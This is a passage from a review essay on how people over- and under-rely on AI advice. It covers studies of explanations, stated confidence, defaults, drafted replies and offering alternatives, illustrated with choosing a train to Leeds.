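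Schemmer and colleagues reported severe under-reliance in an experiment where 200 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Without explanations, participants who started with a wrong answer switched to correct advice only 29.6% of the time. Those who started with a correct answer and received wrong advice kept their answer 71.9% of the time.

Participants kept 71.9% of their right answers when the advice was wrong, which means they abandoned 28.1% of them. They switched about equally often when the advice was right, so they seem to have been reluctant to change their answers more than able to tell good advice from bad. The 71.9% therefore doesn't support Schemmer and colleagues' interpretation that participants could recognise wrong advice.

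It is also debatable whether participants should have followed the AI's advice more often. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right exactly half the time. Participants were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% after seeing the advice. They rejected most of the advice that could have corrected their mistakes, but they would still have done slightly better by ignoring the AI altogether.

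The diagnostic trial by Goh and colleagues is stronger evidence, because physicians barely improved with a language model that scored much higher on its own. In the hotel-review result from the 2024 meta-analysis, people with AI similarly reached 69% accuracy when they could have reached 73% by copying its answers.

How much people under-rely probably depends on how good the AI seems. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Dunning and colleagues in which people relied too much on highly skilled AI agents and too little on less skilled ones. People also have to judge their own ability, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) argues that an illusion of competence can hinder appropriate reliance. Someone who overestimates how well they know the trains to Leeds sees little reason to take the assistant's suggestion. The kind of task may matter too. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier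 work in which people were less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks.

### When people check

One explanation for both kinds of error comes from Vasconcelos and colleagues, who propose that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain from being right. In this account, people accept the answer unchecked when checking would take too much effort for what is at stake. This develops the idea that automation bias saves effort, but treats reliance as a choice that designers can influence by making answers easier to check.

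It would also explain why explanations had often failed to reduce over-reliance. In earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For example, a participant who had to read a passage to answer a question saved little effort by reading the AI's argument about it.

Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had scored in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

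In the first study, with 340 participants, people given no explanations accepted more wrong exits in medium mazes than in small ones. The highlighted path made no clear difference in small or medium mazes but reduced over-reliance in large ones, where finding the way alone took the most work. The researchers had expected it to help in medium mazes too.

The second study replaced the highlighted path with written directions ("left, left, up, right"). People accepted more wrong exits with the directions than with the highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation. In the third study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong exit in this condition, though it had only 15 participants.

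In a fourth study, 114 participants accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. This is the best evidence that reliance is partly a choice, because a larger bonus doesn't make a maze easier. The results for large mazes, by contrast, could just mean that people tried to check the exit and got lost. In the fifth study, 76 participants put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand, and on explanations for harder mazes.

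A maze is an unusually favourable test because anyone can see when a line crosses a wall, and the simulated AI always showed its true path. An assistant's explanation of why the 07:33 is the best train may sound plausible without containing anything that would make an error as easy to see.

### Explanations that persuade

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) found that greater transparency was associated with more reliance on both right and wrong advice. Two hundred participants judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. The researchers altered some of the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time.

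Participants who found the AI more transparent switched more often to right answers and also to wrong ones, by almost the same amount. In Matschak and colleagues' statistical model, transparency was directly associated with fewer switches to wrong answers. But participants who found the AI more transparent also considered it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both views were associated with more switches to wrong answers.

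The experiment doesn't establish that explanations caused over-reliance. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned the explanations, but measured perceived transparency with a questionnaire after the task. Participants who had often followed the AI may have made sense of their choices by rating it as clear and competent. The correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches was 0.105, too weak to distinguish from zero with 200 people.

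Other experiments give mixed results. When Schemmer and colleagues highlighted the words that had influenced the AI's verdict on a hotel review, participants switched to correct advice 38.9% of the time, compared with 29.6% without highlighting. They kept their own correct answers about as often in both cases. The improvement was only just statistically significant, but it suggests that explanations can reduce under-reliance without an equal increase in over-reliance.

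In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 when it split its advice into parts. But they did not measurably help people distinguish right advice from wrong. Participants correctly overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant. Agreeing with the AI more often raises the appropriate reliance score whenever the AI is usually right, even if people are no better at spotting its errors.

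The same problem affects the meta-analyses. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect. In the 2026 data, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone, but some of this improvement could come from people following a stronger AI more often.

Much of the disagreement may arise because explanations differ in what they let people check. A highlighted path lets people check whether the exit is right, while a list of influential features shows only what affected the AI's estimate of a car's price. In the hotel-review data that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, telling people the AI's accuracy did more to help them choose when to follow it than showing them a heatmap of influential words. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants who used the AI's explanations reported relying on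 it more, while those who used the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. For the Leeds train, a link to the timetable would give the user something to check, unlike the explanation "This service suits your schedule".

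## What makes a single recommendation hard to refuse

Pushiness is the pressure that an assistant's way of presenting advice, apart from the advice's content or quality, puts on the user to accept it. For example, two assistants might recommend the 07:33 train to Leeds on the same evidence. One says "The 07:33 is direct and arrives before ten" and leaves the user to decide. The other says "Book the 07:33, it's definitely your best option" above a preselected seat and a large "Pay" button, which is harder to refuse. Experimenters can measure pushiness by keeping the advice the same, changing the presentation and counting how many more people accept.

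An assistant persuades by reasons when it gives the user information to weigh, such as that every other train takes an hour longer. It coerces when it removes the option to refuse or penalizes refusal, for example by not planning the rest of the trip until the user has bought the ticket. A pushy assistant, whose advice may still be good, lets the user refuse but makes refusing more work or makes the user less sure about it.

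People can accept an argument without responding to its reasons. If they were responding to the reasons, true claims should be easier to argue for than false ones. In the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), true claims were easier to argue for only when participants talked back and forth with the AI and were already confident of the right answer. When participants lacked confidence or read only a fixed hint, the AI argued for false claims just as effectively. Participants who got no feedback on their answers found a model that had been wrong on every previous question as persuasive as one that had always been right.

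### Instruction or description

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of wording. They showed 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the man was white or African-American, and whether the summary indicated that he was Muslim.

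Some participants decided without advice. The rest got advice from a language model. In half of the advice groups, the model was biased and recommended calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was worded either as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a description ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

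Without advice, neither race nor religion significantly affected decisions to call the police. With biased instructions, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 54% higher for African-American men than for white men, and 49% higher for Muslim men than for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. Among non-experts, the odds were 55% and 72% higher. With biased descriptions, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a significant disparity.

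The table shows how much a recommendation or flag for the police multiplied the odds that participants called them. A value of 1 means no effect.

| Participants and model | Instruction | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts, unbiased model | 2.87 | 1.18 |
| Non-experts, biased model | 3.82 | 0.99 |

Descriptions also weakened the influence of the unbiased model. Non-experts did not respond significantly to flags from either model, so the gentler wording protected them from bad advice but also lost them the benefit of good advice. Clinicians did respond to the unbiased model's flags. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model flagged so many calls that clinicians found it unreasonable. If so, the description let clinicians use their own judgement, but the evidence for this is weak because the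 margins of error for the two clinician figures overlap.

The groups also differed in more than wording. Participants in the instruction groups saw a recommendation for every call, while those in the description groups saw nothing when the model favoured medical help. A flag for violence also does not name an action, so participants had to decide for themselves whether the risk called for the police, and that extra step may have mattered more than the tone.

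### Stated confidence

Words like "definitely" and "probably" can help users decide how readily to follow a recommendation, if the assistant is right more often when it sounds sure. But when an assistant sounds surer than the evidence justifies, it pressures users to accept.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on half the puzzles, while people in a pilot study were right on about 26%. On 15 puzzles the label was either high or low. It matched the answer's correctness on eight of these (right with high confidence, or wrong with low) and misled on the other seven, so it was hardly better than chance. Participants could not know this, and the first three puzzles contained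 no wrong answers or misleading labels.

Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles where the label fitted and by 2 points where it was misleading. Fregosi and colleagues also calculated two indices of bias. One compares how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice with how often they kept their answer. The other compares how often people kept a wrong answer despite right advice with how often they switched. For both, a value above 1 means the harmful choice was more common.

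| AI's stated confidence | Giving up a right answer | Keeping a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

When the AI expressed high confidence, more people accepted its wrong advice, but most participants who had the right answer still kept it. Low confidence had a larger effect. When the AI gave the right answer but sounded unsure, people mostly stayed with their own mistake. Everyone did the same puzzles in the same order, and each combination of confidence label and correctness covered only a few of them, so some of these differences may come from the puzzles themselves.

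Participants rated the usefulness of confident advice at 2.48 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.87 for unconfident advice. A company that tuned its assistant to such ratings would make it sound more confident. Language models already tend to sound confident. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites one study in which models seldom used words such as "possibly", and another in which they reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were.

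Hedging every recommendation would not solve the problem. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites work in which hedging made people less confident and less willing to accept answers, but no more accurate. Even informative confidence scores may not improve decisions. The paper also describes a study by Zhang and colleagues in which people sensibly accepted more of the high-confidence recommendations, but their decisions were no better overall because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. A track record may be a better guide, since Rechkemmer and Yin found that the accuracy people had observed affected acceptance more than stated confidence did. But someone who asks an assistant about trains to Leeds only twice a year will have few chances to observe its accuracy.

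### Defaults and preselected options

A default is the option a person gets by doing nothing. If the assistant fills in the 07:33 departure, a window seat and travel insurance, the user has to act to avoid any of them.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. All compared an opt-out choice, where the option applied unless people declined it, with an opt-in choice, where they had to ask for it. The opt-out version increased uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices. The effect varied widely. It was positive and significant in 46 results, not significant in ten and significantly negative in two.

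Defaults can work because they seem to be advice ("endorsement"), because they seem to be what the person already has ("endowment"), or because accepting them takes less effort. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had larger effects in consumer choices and when endorsement or endowment was involved. A train preselected by an assistant is a consumer choice with a strong element of endorsement, since the user has just asked the assistant for advice.

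The size of the effect is disputed. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed a broad collection of studies on nudges, which are changes in presentation that steer people without removing options. Journals tend to publish positive results, and correcting for this reduced the average effect from 0.43 to 0.04. For changes to the structure of a choice, a group that naturally includes defaults, the corrected estimate was 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. Jachimowicz and colleagues had checked their own collection for the same problem and concluded that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* puts the effect of defaults at 0.58, but this is based on only 14 results.

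Time pressure may explain some of the variation. *The Limits of Defaults* found in experiments that preselecting an option gave it an advantage when people had to decide quickly, but little or none when they had longer. A preselected ticket would therefore have the most influence on a user already hurrying to the station.

Jachimowicz and colleagues stopped collecting studies in May 2017, before today's assistants existed. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) is a closer test, although it concerned answers to questions, not preselected purchases. In its five experiments, access to AI advice that was usually wrong nearly ended participants' willingness to answer "I don't know". This happened both when the advice appeared by default and when participants could choose whether to see it, so having the advice available seems to have been enough.

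Defaults can also influence the assistant. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), AI shopping agents chose a preselected product about 92% of the time without extended reasoning and 86% with it, where an even split would be 50%. People may be less easily swayed on shopping pages. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), short promotional nudges shifted human choices by about 10 percentage points, while some shifted agents' choices by more than 50. A shop's default could therefore reach the user as the assistant's own recommendation, without the user seeing that the shop had preselected it.

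### Finished drafts

An assistant that writes a complete email or report makes dozens of small recommendations at once. Doctors now see this in patient portals, where software drafts replies to patients' messages for a doctor to edit and send.

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians catch errors in such drafts. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they gave 20 primary care physicians a simulated inbox with 18 messages and a draft reply to each. Four drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of these. For each faulty draft, at least 13 physicians missed the error, and only one physician addressed all four. In a survey, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. No real patient received the replies. All the physicians worked from drafts, so the study can't show how many errors they would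 have made writing the replies themselves.

A doctor who writes a reply has to work out from the patient's message what the patient needs to know, whereas a doctor who edits a draft looks for mistakes in a text where those choices have already been made. This makes omissions hard to catch, because nothing in the draft shows that a warning to go to hospital is missing. The faulty drafts in the simulation included harmful omissions as well as factual errors.

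In one example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, a physician kept a draft's first paragraph unchanged and added details about the patient to the second. In another, the physician cut a 103-word draft to 59 words. These may have been good edits, but in both cases the physician started from the draft.

A draft also often appears before the user has decided whether to write at all. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York whose software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never received a response. The software gave them a draft to consider even when a message may not have needed a reply. If an assistant drafts "Hi Sam, I'm on the 07:33", the user may improve the greeting without asking whether Sam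 needs to know.

However, the professionals in New York often refused the drafts, and overall use was only 19.4%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low adoption in real-world pilots, and nearly all drafts needed editing before a clinician could send them. These findings are compatible with the simulation, because a doctor can ignore most drafts and still miss an error in one they use. Drafts may not save time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The analysis found that AI drafts often created more editing work than they saved, as Shryock (2026) reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*.

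Suggested phrases can also be hard to refuse, though on a smaller scale. If a user types "I think the new timetable is" and the software offers "a big improvement", the user can accept the phrase with one key but has to find other words to refuse it. They may end up sending an opinion they did not set out to express. Counts of medical errors and edits don't measure this influence, because the sentence contains no mistake to find.

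### Being told the move

A recommendation can affect later decisions it doesn't cover. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues describe a chess experiment in an article for the Wharton School. About 300 players from 55 countries, 36 of them with master titles, played full games under three conditions. In some games, the AI showed players the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it marked the same moments as important but left the players to find the move themselves. In the rest, they played without help.

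Players who saw the best move played better at that moment, but made more mistakes and took longer to decide in the moves that followed. Players who saw only the warning slowed down, and their play improved both at that moment (though by less) and afterwards. Both kinds of help were better than none.

Poulidis and colleagues attribute the later decline to lost effort, in what they call the "uncharted waters" effect. A player who is given the move does not have to study the position and is then less prepared for the next one.

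That name also suits another explanation, in which the player has tried just as hard but the recommended move leads to a position that is too difficult. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, point out that a chess engine picks the best move on the assumption that perfect play will follow. They instead estimate how a person of a given skill would do afterwards:

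gain from a move = expected result if the assistant makes that move and the person plays on − expected result if the person plays on alone

Suppose the engine's top-ranked move wins with perfect play, but a club player would win from there only half the time. Another move that the same player would win with 60% of the time is the better recommendation. Narayanan and colleagues estimated these chances from 256 million positions in online games, then tested the method with 20 players over 600 games. Its recommendations significantly improved the results of low- and mid-skill players, and did as well as the engine's moves for high-skill players.

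Both explanations may be true, but they call for different designs. If players stop thinking, the assistant should sometimes withhold the answer. If the positions are too hard, it can still give an answer, but should choose one that the person can carry through. For example, the fastest route to Leeds might include a four-minute change at Doncaster, which suits someone who knows the platforms, but a stranger would do better on a slower direct train. A study could separate the explanations by comparing players who received a move with players who found the same move after a warning, since both then face the same position. The players who found it would probably be stronger, so the comparison would have to account for skill.

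### When firm advice works better

Pressure does not always do harm, and more prescriptive advice can lead to better decisions. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports this result from an experiment on sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In the experiment, 228 critical care physicians chose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for difficult simulated cases. Some saw one recommended treatment, while others saw treatments to avoid. Five sepsis experts had rated the possible choices beforehand.

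The advice was often poor. Physicians who always followed the recommendation would have chosen an optimal treatment 31.8% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without AI. In practice, physicians who saw the recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, significantly more often than those who saw treatments to avoid (42.9%), but not significantly more often than those without AI.

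Physicians chose exactly the treatment the AI recommended in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% without AI, and the increase was about as large for poor advice as for good. But when the advice was poor, many physicians chose a treatment close to the recommended one, such as the same drug dose with a little more fluid, and these choices were optimal much more often than choices further from the recommendation. One physician reported feeling as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision", and said this led them to think longer about the patient.

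This may explain part of the difference from the hotline experiment. Someone choosing between the police and medical help can only accept or refuse a recommendation, whereas the physicians had 14 to 16 treatments to choose from and could follow one partway. Their specialist knowledge also helped, because they could tell which way to adjust.

Novices have less knowledge to draw on when adjusting a recommendation. In the chess experiment, expert players got more than 70% of the benefit of a recommended move from a warning alone, but weaker players got less from warnings and often needed more explicit help. Telling a beginner that a position is critical doesn't tell them what to look for. The non-experts in the hotline experiment also made little use of a flag.

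In some emergencies there is no time to deliberate. Poulidis and colleagues give the example of collision-avoidance orders to pilots. If a display only described the other aircraft's path, the pilots could lose seconds they need working out what to do.

The evidence from emergency medicine is less clear. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 35 medical providers had limited time to decide whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. They made more correct decisions with an AI summary and recommendation than with no AI, even though the recommendation was occasionally wrong, and they took no longer. The summary alone brought no significant improvement over no AI, but the two AI versions did not differ significantly, so the recommendation may not have caused the improvement. The recommendation also appeared at the end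 of each case, when many providers had already reached a first decision and could use it as a check. Some providers welcomed that check, while others worried that the recommendation would bias them.

A warning that makes people suspicious of everything an accurate AI suggests can lower their scores, and firm wording can raise them in the same way. Suppose a user answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability h and the assistant with probability a. If firmer wording makes the user accept the assistant's answer in an extra share s of their disagreements, regardless of who is right, the user's expected score changes by:

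s × (a − h)

If a user is right 70% of the time and an assistant's wording leads them to accept its answer in an extra 30% of disagreements, their accuracy rises by 7.5 percentage points when the assistant is right 95% of the time. It falls by 4.5 points when the assistant is right only 55% of the time.

But a model's average performance can mislead. When Sivaraman and colleagues tested their sepsis model on the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes overall than the treatments clinicians had chosen. In cases where the viable treatments varied widely, its advantage shrank significantly and may have reversed. Firm wording based on the overall result would have put the most unwarranted pressure on doctors where they most needed help. An assistant could instead use firm wording for an ordinary Friday journey, and switch to "The 07:33 is direct, but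 I couldn't check for engineering works" when it lacks the information to be sure.

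## Offering alternatives

An assistant that shows several options puts less pressure on the user than one that shows a single train above a "Pay" button. Whether the user chooses better depends on the alternatives, and "alternatives" can mean four different things.

A ranked list comes from one system, as when the assistant shows the 07:33, 07:52 and 08:15 trains in order of preference. A second opinion comes from another source, such as a colleague who knows the line or a different AI model. A contrast compares the recommended option with the one the user would probably have picked ("The 08:15 is cheaper, but you'd have to change at Doncaster"). The assistant can also give evidence for and against each train without recommending any of them.

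The argument for offering alternatives has three premises: users compare the options they see, the list includes a better option than the one they would otherwise take, and they can recognise it. Each premise can hold in some cases without the user gaining anything overall. Suppose the train an assistant lists first is the wrong choice in 20 of 100 requests, and a better one appears further down in 12 of those 20. If the user looks past the first train half the time, they see the better one in 6 cases. If they recognise it in two thirds of those, they avoid 4 mistakes. But they also look further in 40 of the 80 cases where the first train was right. If they switch to a worse train in one tenth of those, they make 4 new mistakes, as many as they avoided.

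### Second opinions

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran three experiments whose analyses they had registered in advance. Participants judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 15 of them. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw another person's verdict on every review. The researchers took these verdicts from people who had done the task without AI, choosing those whose answers had matched the AI's most often (77% of the time), about half the time, or least often (30%).

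Every version lowered over-reliance and raised under-reliance. With the high-agreement peers, participants followed the AI's wrong verdicts about 12 percentage points less often and rejected its right ones about 6 points more often. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, participants avoided about 0.6 errors and made about 0.9 new ones over 20 reviews, though the difference in accuracy was not significant. With shifts of this size, a second opinion would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about two thirds of the time.

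Participants became less likely to follow the AI when the peer disagreed with it, whether or not the AI was right, but no more likely to follow it when the peer agreed. Many of the peers also gave poor advice. The agreement rates that Lu and colleagues report imply that the high-agreement peers were right on about 72% of the reviews, the middle group on 52%, and the low-agreement peers on 42%, which is worse than chance. Yet over-reliance fell most with the low-agreement peers, so participants were probably reacting more to the disagreement than to the quality of the advice.

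In the second experiment, 516 people saw either no second opinion or one labelled as coming from another person or another AI model. The label made no significant difference. But the opinions under both labels came from the same people, so the result doesn't show the effect of a real second model, which might make the same mistakes as the first. Two of the four groups with second opinions were significantly less accurate than people who had only the AI.

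The third experiment, with 336 people, gave some participants a button for requesting a second opinion, which only about a third of them pressed. Under-reliance still rose among those who had the button, and over-reliance did not fall significantly. Lu and colleagues then compared 31 people who had consulted high-agreement peers at least once with similar participants who had no button. Over-reliance was 47% among those who asked and 61% among those without the button, with no significant rise in under-reliance. Under-reliance did rise among 44 people who consulted low-agreement peers.

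The result for the 31 participants is encouraging but weak. It comes from an exploratory analysis, and people who ask for a second opinion may differ from those who don't even after matching on age, education and test scores. The participants also weren't very good at judging when to ask, requesting an opinion on 51% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right.

### A contrast with the likely mistake

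In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2025), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters such as Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The contrastive version named resistance training as the exercise many people would choose for her, recommended pilates, and explained only how the two differ in flexibility. The ordinary version gave every reason for pilates. The researchers predicted the popular choice with a statistical model trained on answers from people who had worked without help.

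Participants did five tasks alone, then 14 with help, then five more alone. On the last five tasks, people who had seen contrasts with the popular choice got 47% right, compared with 39% after ordinary explanations and 32% for people who never had the AI's help. These figures are adjusted for how well each person did at the start. During the assisted tasks, the contrast made no significant difference to accuracy, and over-reliance was 58% with either kind of explanation.

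Buçinca and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement in over-reliance to how they designed the AI's wrong advice. When the simulated AI erred, it recommended the mistake people were most likely to make and contrasted it with their next most likely mistake. The right answer was still in the menu, but nothing in the explanation pointed to it. Participants were therefore comparing two poor exercises and may have chosen the better one.

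This can't be the whole explanation. Another group answered first and then saw the AI's choice contrasted with their own, which could be the right one, and their over-reliance was 59%. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that an explanation that addresses a person's own answer is more persuasive, even when it is wrong. Contrasts therefore look more useful for teaching than for catching errors. A traveller might learn from them that cheaper trains to Leeds usually involve a change, but still book the wrong train when the assistant makes a mistake.

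### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects that contrastive explanations only justify the machine's choice. Miller imagines two friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster tells you what you should do and defends it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. In a survey during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, though the names favor Prudence.

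Miller calls Prudence's approach "evaluative AI" and bases it on research into how experts decide. They use intuition to narrow the field to a few likely options, then look for evidence for and against each. A recommendation fixes their attention on one option too early and makes them judge the machine's reasoning as well as the options. Miller intends the approach for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes and enough time to explore, so it would suit a decision to move to Leeds better than a choice of train. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a medical system that rules out unlikely skin conditions and shows the doctor the evidence for and against those that remain, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma.

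An early test supported the idea. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people to judge whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's answer with the evidence for it. Another saw evidence for and against all three prices, but no answer. The researchers measured how strongly each feature of a house counted for or against a price with this formula:

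weight of evidence = log (probability of the feature if the hypothesis is true / probability of the feature if it is false)

Newness counts in favour of a high price if new houses are four times as common among high-priced homes as among the rest, but it has zero weight if they are equally common in both groups.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw only the evidence ended up with its answer in 53.3% of cases, compared with 73.9% for those who saw its recommendation. When it was right, they chose a different answer more often, in 24.4% of cases compared with 17.8%. This is a better trade-off than second opinions achieved, but the AI was wrong on half the houses, which favours any design that makes people follow it less. Because there were three possible prices, people who avoided the AI's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

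*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. Kornowicz scored them by the average squared difference between their estimates and the outcomes (1 if the individual earned more than the median, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

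| Help available | Average score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence behind two buttons | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in score were not significant, but people took longer to use the evidence. The version with buttons was closest to Miller's proposal, because people could choose what to examine. Only 63% of that group opened the evidence for all four individuals. People with any kind of AI help also mentioned fewer of the individuals' characteristics when explaining their decisions, so the evidence seems to have replaced some of their own thinking.

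Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for effects that accuracy doesn't capture. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the designs. Benk and Miller then used signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell real themes from false ones (d′) from the amount of evidence a person requires before saying yes (c):

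d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes that the person accepts, F is the share of false themes they accept, and Z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. Someone who accepts 50% of real themes and 5% of false ones has a d′ of about 1.64 and a c of 0.82. If they start to accept 60% and 8%, d′ hardly changes because they are no better at telling real themes from false ones, but c falls to about 0.58 because they accept themes more readily.

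All three designs with a recommendation lowered the threshold c by 0.19 to 0.34 compared with no AI. Evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which was not significant. Benk and Miller regard the lower threshold as a hidden bias, and in their example of identifying criminal suspects it would lead to more false accusations. But in the experiment, people without AI had a very cautious threshold of 1.16, so they missed many real themes. Whether a lower threshold does harm depends on whether false alarms or misses are worse. The evidence-only design took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for a plain recommendation.

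### Help before the decision

Pilots think about where they might land before an emergency happens. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger et al., 2024) built on this habit in a flight-simulator study with 32 professional pilots. All the pilots had a table of nearby airports for emergencies. For one group, the software also recommended up to three airports once something went wrong. For another, it instead marked possible problems, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight. A third group had both features, and a fourth had only the table.

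In one scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. Pilots who had followed the marks during the flight could plan for an emergency before it happened, and those who had both marks and recommendations used the recommendation to confirm their plan. Pilots with both features decided 82 seconds faster on average than pilots with recommendations alone, but the evidence for this difference is weak because each group had eight pilots. Nearly all the pilots chose Casablanca, whichever version they had.

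Another scenario tested over-reliance. Hamburg airport closed, and the software, which had no information about traffic at any airport, gave Hanover as its top recommendation, though many other diverted flights were heading there. Six of the eight pilots who had only recommendations chose Hanover without considering traffic, as did four who had only the marks, three who had both features and one who had the plain table. Only the difference between the recommendations-only and plain-table groups was statistically significant.

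The marks could mislead too. The software marked a slightly wet runway at Berlin in red, and several pilots found the red hard to ignore even though they considered the runway safe. One said it had made Hanover look more attractive.

### Three lists that don't help

The premises fail in different ways on different lists.

| List for the Leeds journey | Do people compare? | Is there a better option? | Can they recognise it? |
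|---|---|---|---|
| Three trains, all affected by engineering works missing from the assistant's data | Perhaps | No | No, because nothing on the list mentions the works |
| The 07:33 and a slower, dearer 06:10 | Yes | No, if the better train is missing from the list | They can see only that the 07:33 beats the 06:10 |
| Five trains, with the user always taking the top one | No | Perhaps | They never look at it |

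The missing traffic data in the pilot study is an error of the first kind, since it affected every airport in the table. Evidence for and against each option can fail in the same way. One house in the study by Le and colleagues was in the high price range, but all the evidence favoured a medium price, and every participant who saw the full set of evidence and explained their choices chose medium. A second source helps only if it makes different mistakes, and even the human peers in the film-review experiments often made the same ones as the AI. The high-agreement group repeated 60% of the AI's errors.

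Designers can make it more likely that the set contains the right option. Kornowicz cites an experiment by Cresswell and colleagues in which conformal prediction helped people classify images more accurately. This method makes a list long enough to include the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar approach in pathology. The software directs the pathologist to suspicious parts of an image and is set to miss very few tumours, so a pathologist who finds nothing there can be fairly confident about the rest of the image. Neither method would help with engineering works that the system has no data about.

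The slow 06:10 in the table is a decoy, a plainly worse option that makes another look good. The contrasts between two wrong exercises are similar, although Buçinca and colleagues don't call them decoys. Over-reliance was 58% both with these contrasts and with ordinary explanations. It should have been higher with the contrasts if they had made the wrong recommendation more attractive, which suggests that a poor comparison may fail to help without doing extra harm.

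Taking the first item is sometimes sensible. In the heart-attack scenario, at least six of the eight pilots who had only the marks considered just the first airport in the table. The table was sorted by flying time, which mattered most to the passenger. A list of trains sorted by price would likewise suit a traveller on a tight budget, but not one who has to be in Leeds by ten. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) proposes ranking the hypotheses in Miller's approach while letting users add evidence or change its weight. This gives a hurried user a first item to take, although the ranking is not meant as a final decision.

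### One answer or a page of results

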